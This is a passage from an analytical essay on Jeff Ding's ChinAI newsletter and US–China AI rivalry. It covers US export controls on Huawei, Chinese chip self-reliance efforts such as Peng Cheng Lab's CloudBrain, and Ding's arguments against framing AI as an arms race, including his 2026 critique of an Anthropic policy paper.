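The companies that BIS listed in October were as confident in public as Huawei had been. iFlytek's chairman told employees that "no power can stop us", and Meiya Pico assured investors that it could easily replace its foreign components. Chinese commentators were less sure. CSET cites a warning in *Securities Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, that the more sophisticated products relied on imported chips. The technology commentator Tie Liu said that Nvidia's AI chips were better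 than any Chinese ones, but expected that, after a "very painful" adjustment, the listings would help China's chip makers by forcing companies to buy from them.

### The 5G slides

On 22 August, three days after BIS listed the 46 additional affiliates, Ren emailed all Huawei employees to recommend a 100-slide deck called "5G: Empowering AI and Smart Manufacturing". The slides had already gone viral in China. Ding and an anonymous contributor translated them for issue #69 of 6 October. A blog reposted the issue as *Meanwhile, in Chinese 5G and Artificial Intelligence*.

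Wang Xiwen, who sat on the science and technology commission of the Jiusan Society, a small political party made up mostly of scientists, engineers and teachers, wrote the slides and had used them to teach local officials and entrepreneurs about 5G. They begin with the technology and the radio bands that each Chinese operator had received, then turn to the uses of 5G in AI and manufacturing. Wang argued that cars need to be connected as well as intelligent to fit into a city's transport network. He expected 5G to help factories replace rigid production lines with flexible ones. He also compared China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, with Germany's Industry 4.0.

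The contributor was struck by the range of the slides, from farming and medicine to courts, and inferred that building all this would take the whole of society and would not suit rigid direction from the top. Wang did not make this claim. Ding commented that 5G is part of a technological system that will affect many fields, rather than a single technology with one use.

The slides show that Ren wanted his staff to think about demand for Huawei's products while the company was short of American parts. They are not evidence of Huawei's internal plans, since Wang did not work there. Huawei was also working on the foundations that the Huxiu writer had found missing. The day after Ren's email, it launched the Ascend 910 chip and its own deep learning framework, MindSpore, as reported in CGTN's *Huawei unveils AI chip and computing framework* (2019).

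### Peng Cheng Lab

Issue #73, which contains Ding's criticism of BAAI, also covers Peng Cheng Lab, a more practical attempt to reduce China's dependence on American technology. The Guangdong provincial government opened the lab in 2018, and the city of Shenzhen funds and manages it. Its partners included Huawei, Tencent and ZTE. At the Beijing conference, the lab's director, Gao Wen, said that two American companies, Xilinx and Altera, had nearly 90 per cent of the market for FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task after manufacture. He said that Nvidia had nearly 70 per cent of the world market for GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. Gao also listed high-end sensors as a weakness.

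The lab's main project was CloudBrain, a computing service for universities, research institutes and small companies that could not afford their own. CloudBrain 1 had 100 petaflops of computing power, or 100 million billion calculations a second, and the lab expected to build a machine ten times as powerful the next year. The lab also ran a code-hosting site, Zhihui, largely in case the US cut off access to GitHub.

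The anonymous contributor doubted that either project would achieve much, and quoted Toner and Laskai's argument about network effects. Researchers want the framework that their collaborators use, and a widely used framework tends to be better maintained, so a latecomer struggles to displace it. The contributor thought the same applied to code-hosting sites. That is a good argument against Zhihui as a rival to GitHub, but a weaker one against it as a backup, because if Chinese programmers had lost GitHub, their collaborators in China would have needed a new site too.

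Ding was more positive about CloudBrain because researchers lacked access to computing power. But he doubted the headline number, because CloudBrain 1 seemed to be a set of separate machines, including a supercomputer in Guangzhou and a server cluster in Hefei, rather than one integrated computer. This matters because the chips that train a large model must exchange results constantly, and long distances slow them down. CloudBrain 1 also contained Nvidia GPUs alongside Huawei's and Cambricon's chips, so even the lab trying to stop using American hardware still relied on it.

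### What happened to Huawei's chips and software

In May 2020 BIS closed the gap that had let Huawei keep buying foreign-made chips. It extended its controls to certain products that foreign factories make with American technology, whenever the seller knows they are going to Huawei (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). HiSilicon designed chips but relied on other companies to make them. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, Huawei began to lose access that year to the advanced factories of Taiwan's TSMC. It turned to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which had less advanced machines and at one point, by one estimate, got only about 20 usable chips per 100. The anonymous critic had worried mostly about design, licences and users, but the lack of access to advanced factories proved at least as serious.

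Huawei nevertheless survived, and RUSI reports that Huawei's main phones now run on its own Kirin chips and HarmonyOS. In September 2025 the company announced four more generations of Ascend chips, a plan that Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia’s Void in China* (2025) presents as central to China's push for self-reliance. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts each Ascend 910C at about a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system links 384 of them and reaches 300 petaflops, almost double the Nvidia system used for comparison. This is also three times the figure for CloudBrain 1, although the two figures may not refer to the same kind of arithmetic.

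Huawei did not achieve all of this on its own. The discovery of a TSMC chip inside its Ascend 910B led Washington to tighten its controls in 2024 and make chip factories responsible for checking where their products end up. In February 2025 Ren reportedly announced a "Spare Tyre 2.0" plan with 2,000 Chinese companies. It aims for 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the supply chain by 2028, which suggests that the original spare tyres were not enough.

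The critic's argument about ecosystems has held up better than the forecast of Huawei's death. Huawei released MindSpore as open-source software in March 2020, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. But it has also had to build adapters so that developers can keep using PyTorch on its chips, as ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains. This is the network effect the contributor to #73 had in mind. Huawei challenges Nvidia more directly with CANN, the software layer through which programs run on Ascend chips. Trivium China's *Huawei open-sources AI chip software platform CANN* (2025) reports that Huawei promised that August to make all of it open source. Ding returned to CANN in issue #361 in 2026, asking what it can do for China's independent computing capacity.

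CANN's limits were reportedly one reason DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, gave up training a model on Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* also mentions unstable performance and slow connections between the chips. Chinese chips have made more progress in running finished models, which is easier than training them. By October 2025, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), strong Chinese models were running on Huawei's and Cambricon's chips, and developers had begun to train some models on domestic hardware.

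Tie Liu's prediction that the restrictions would help Chinese chip makers therefore looks at least partly right. Hugging Face also links US controls to faster Chinese chip production, but only as a correlation, and Beijing had been pursuing self-sufficiency since well before the listings. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that Chinese companies' AI chips still don't match Nvidia's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) likewise describes a narrowing gap with major bottlenecks. MERICS also describes the industry as having few players at the bottom and many on top, which is close to the Huxiu writer's 2019 complaint.

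The US has kept adding to the Entity List, which included about 160 organisations linked to Huawei by October 2025, according to RUSI. By then, Beijing was also pressing Chinese companies to stop using American chips. After President Trump announced a 15 per cent charge on Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China, the Chinese government told leading cloud companies to halt new purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip while it investigated alleged security risks.

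In July 2026 analysts from the Asia Society asked people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai how Chinese companies were coping. The society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Laboratories still wanted more advanced chips, and their engineers were spending much of their time adapting models to domestic ones. Export controls and the Entity List had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. The goodwill gesture Chinese participants requested most often was the removal of companies from the list, which requires a unanimous vote under the procedure BIS described in 2019.

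## Ding's case against describing AI as a US–China race

In 2019, while Washington was cutting Huawei off from American technology, Ding was telling American officials and journalists that they misunderstood Chinese AI. He objected in particular to the idea of an "AI arms race" between the United States and China. He had already argued against it in November 2018 in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner. They warned in its subtitle of "zero-sum thinking", the assumption that whatever one country gains the other must lose.

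Ding argues that Western accounts overstate China's AI capabilities, largely because they rely on things that are easy to count, such as patents and papers, without comparing countries properly or assessing the quality of the work. They also credit people, companies and ideas to one country when these have moved back and forth between the US and China. In his view, governments that rely on such accounts will misjudge the threat. Ding told Vanian that misinformation could lead the US to overreact to China or adopt misguided policies.

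Ding assessed China's AI strength in 2019 and also explained how to measure any country's. His assessment of China could go out of date without weakening his advice on measurement.

### Counting without comparing

Ding complained to Vanian that people often write about Chinese AI in a "vacuum", with little comparison to other countries. Some reports put China ahead of the US in AI patents and research papers but left out that researchers outside China cited American patents and papers more often. Ding took this as a sign that the Chinese work might be of lower quality. He also doubted claims that China's population gave it a huge AI workforce. There was no standard for counting AI specialists, and some people who claimed AI expertise had only an associate or technical certificate.

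Vanian's article gives another example of a missing comparison. China was said to have an advantage in facial recognition because it had a database of over a billion faces, but the FBI had one of more than 640 million.

Weighting papers and patents by citations is better than simply counting them, but the language asymmetry Ding describes is a reason for caution. If few Western researchers can read Chinese, they will seldom cite work in Chinese, however good it is. Citations from abroad would understate the quality of Chinese work, especially patents. The problem is smaller for papers that Chinese researchers publish at international conferences, as Megvii's team did with Objects365.

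### The testimony of June 2019

Ding gave the fullest version of his argument to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) on 7 June 2019. The hearing was about China's pursuit of AI, new materials and new energy, according to the transcript in USCC's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). Toner also testified.

Ding built his written testimony around what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People discuss a country's AI capability as if it were a single quantity, but AI is a loose label for many technologies, and a country can be good at some of them and poor at others. A question such as "Is China ahead in AI?" therefore has no clear answer until someone specifies what they are comparing. In CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, which summarises the testimony, Ding breaks up the "fuzzy concept" of national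 AI capabilities in three ways:

- by scientific and technological inputs and outputs, which include the patents and papers that people usually count;
- by layer of the industry, from the foundation (such as chips) through the technology to the applications;
- by subfield, such as computer vision, natural language processing and "predictive intelligence".

If a Chinese company sells excellent facial recognition software that runs on Nvidia processors, a single national score counts it only in China's favour. Ding's scheme treats it as evidence that China is strong in computer vision and applications but depends on the US for the processors at the foundation.

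Ding concluded that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI technology, and that the US had structural advantages. In issue #73, he recommended a comparison by Stefan Torges, who similarly found that American institutions led the world on almost every indicator. Torges had drawn on Ding's testimony, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

The scheme makes it harder to conceal a weak comparison with a general claim, but it doesn't include weights for its parts. Someone who cares mostly about applications could accept all of Ding's findings and still rank China higher than he did. National strength in AI is also a poor guide to harm, since police in Xinjiang could use AI to track people whether or not China led the world in it.

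### Microsoft Research Asia and the problem of borders

Ding's main example of how the two countries' work had become entangled was Microsoft Research Asia, the company's largest research centre outside its headquarters. Researchers trained there now worked at large Chinese AI companies. Microsoft benefited too. According to *美媒:你或许并不了解的中国人工智能现状*, a Chinese summary of Ding's five lessons by Karen Hao (郝) and Ding Yuqing (丁), Microsoft had a popular chatbot in China and used the country's large user base to improve its AI. A tally by country has to credit such work either to China, where the researchers are, or to the United States, where the owner is, and so misses the other country's part in it.

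(The summary appeared on Huanqiu, the website of the Communist Party tabloid *Global Times*. A Chinese outlet had thus translated an American article about how quickly Chinese outlets translate American articles.)

In April 2019, The China Project suggested that export controls were already ending this kind of research. On the same day, it reported that Microsoft Research Asia had written papers with a Chinese military university. Ding saw the laboratory as evidence that nobody could neatly separate American from Chinese AI, but someone worried about the Chinese military could see it as a reason for the US to try.

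The laboratory's history isn't enough to establish whether the exchange was good for the US. The Entity List soon showed how quickly a government could restrict that exchange.

In 2026 Ding offered new evidence of entanglement in issue #360 of ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The American AI company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Perplexity had earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove censorship. These examples weaken the idea of wholly American and wholly Chinese AI systems, but they differ from the 2019 example because downloading a finished model requires much less trust than running a laboratory together.

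### Where the race story came from

Ding blamed the exaggeration partly on the media and partly on the AI industry. Hao and Ding Yuqing report that he thought some Western insiders deliberately talked of an AI arms race to speed up research. This is plausible, since pointing to a foreign rival helps in arguing for funding, but the summary names none of them.

The evidence about the media is better, because it comes from a journalist describing her own newsroom. In issue #73 Ding recommended "Scary China", an essay by Yuan Yang, then the *Financial Times*'s China technology correspondent. She recalled that the phrase "AI arms race" became prominent in early 2017. She could not remember how it had arrived, but guessed that journalists used it because "it sounded scary. Scary things are important, and important things are newsworthy." Yang thought journalists should take some responsibility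 for this, and asked her colleagues how they might write about China in ways that went beyond fear. Her account explains why the phrase spread but doesn't show that it was wrong, since frightening descriptions are sometimes accurate.

ChinAI also translated a 2019 essay, *A Preliminary Analysis of the Impact of AI on International Relations*, by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who founded a centre for international security and strategy at Tsinghua University. In a passage quoted by the Stanley Center (2020), an American peace and security organisation, she argues for limiting any discussion of AI's effect on international relations to AI technologies themselves. Tsinghua CISS's *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), probably the English version of the essay, is about how AI could change the international order by affecting the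 balance between countries and the norms they follow.

Fu took a clearer position on rivalry that November, at a forum in Beijing where Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also spoke. In *Fu Ying's Remarks on Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), she said the US led in innovation and China in application, and warned against "decoupling", or separating the two countries' technology industries. She said China wanted an interdependent world with common rules for safe and responsible AI. The Beijing AI Principles, released in May, also included a clause against a "malicious AI race".

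Fu's remarks are good evidence of the position China's foreign policy establishment wanted foreigners to hear, but much weaker evidence of what the government intended. China had a great deal to lose from decoupling, so it had good reason to speak against it.

### China's aims

80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* lists the claim that China was winning the AI race among the common beliefs Ding rejects. His indicators count against that claim, but they can't show that the Chinese government wasn't trying to win, because a country can compete in a race while behind.

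Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) directly examined the Chinese government's intentions for AI and national security. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met senior foreign ministry officials, leaders of the military's AI research organisations, think tank experts and company executives. These meetings gave him evidence that patents, papers and market shares couldn't provide. Officials choose what to tell a visiting American, which weakens that evidence, but military planners can't ignore a rival's aims just because its chips are worse. The State Council's 2017 plan had also openly stated China's ambition to lead.

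Allen and Ding were mostly answering different questions rather than taking opposing sides. Allen thanked Ding and other translators for "extremely valuable work", and Ding and colleagues included Allen's report in two parts of their reading list.

The newsletter's most direct reply on the question of China's aims came from Evan Jones, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, in issue #55, which Ding lightly edited. Jones described a meeting of Asia specialists in Washington, where he was shocked by how many assumed that the US and China were in a second Cold War. He argued that the industrial plan Made in China 2025 was meant for a domestic audience, though Washington saw it as a plan to overtake the US. In his view, the Communist Party had to move the economy into advanced manufacturing to stay in power and to escape the "middle-income trap", in which a country stops catching up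 with rich ones. He also described a feedback loop in which American talk of a cold war convinces Chinese officials that the US wants to contain them, and their response then confirms American fears.

Jones drew his impressions from one conference and a handful of conversations, so they are some evidence of the mood in Washington but don't show how widespread it was. His reading of Made in China 2025 is reasonable, but the one he criticises could also be true, because a government can want advanced industry in order to survive at home and also want to overtake its rival. He conceded that the US had good reason to object to forced technology transfer and to the promotion of state-backed companies.

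### The argument in 2026

The American AI company Anthropic takes Chinese competition very seriously, but its paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, still assumes the US is ahead and sets out how to "ensure America stays ahead". That fits Ding's 2019 conclusion that China was not about to overtake the US. But his own example of Perplexity, an American company that offers its subscribers a Chinese model, gives little support to the view that Chinese AI is mostly hype.

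His advice on measurement has aged better. By 2026 an American company thought some Chinese models worth offering, but China still trailed in chips, as Huawei's difficulties show. A single score for each country would hide that difference, which is another example of the abstraction problem.

Ding has meanwhile changed what he measures. His later testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee distinguished innovation (who invents a technology) from diffusion (how widely a country uses it), according to IISTP, a science and technology policy institute at George Washington University. He argued that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by diffusion. He also discussed this distinction, and whether there was an arms race, in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025).

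He used it again in issue #360, where he attacked a paper in which Anthropic argued that the US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Anthropic warned that AI would soon be powerful enough for unprecedented repression and could alter the balance of power, and that there was only "a limited period of time" to act. According to Ding, the paper describes one scenario for 2028 in which the US has a commanding lead and another in which China stays about level with it, resulting in authoritarian leadership in AI. Anthropic's remedy was to try harder to keep export-controlled chips from Chinese laboratories.

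Ding listed seven assumptions in the paper that he thought unfounded. He objected most to the claim that a government could put a new military capability into the field in "weeks, not years". In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, those with uses throughout the economy, diffusion was always slow. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and mattered mostly in communications, transport and logistics rather than in dramatic new weapons. He thought AI would spread just as slowly, even if it helped to build itself. When three OpenAI engineers tried to build a product without writing any code by hand, they spent their Fridays for a time cleaning up "AI slop" and had to reorganise their work around supervising agents, and an army or an economy would have far more to reorganise.

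He also denied that China would adopt equally good models faster than the US. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, the US leads in application, and Fu was wrong to say that China does.

One reader commented that Ding wasn't taking seriously the possibility of massive improvement in a short time, and had dealt with self-improving AI in a sentence. The criticism is fair. Ding joked that transformative AI is "always two years away", but past forecasts that proved premature don't show that the latest one is wrong, and models have kept improving very quickly since May. His argument from diffusion is stronger because it can be true even if that improvement continues. It is weakest in areas where a small team can use a model directly, without reorganising anything else. Hacking is the clearest example, and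 Ding made a partial concession there. He saw "some validity" in Anthropic's claim that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos, which can find security flaws by itself, the Party would have had first access to it. But he pointed out that China's rules on reporting such flaws are ambiguous, and he was not convinced that AI would help attackers more than defenders.

The disagreement about timing matters for export controls. If AI transforms national power within two years, slowing China down now could be worthwhile despite major drawbacks. If it takes a decade or more, Ding argued, the drawbacks matter more, because the controls push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, which future controls could not restrict. He added that tighter controls would undermine cooperation with China on AI safety, which Anthropic said it wanted. He allowed that the controls might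 still be justified, but thought the company should have acknowledged this harm.
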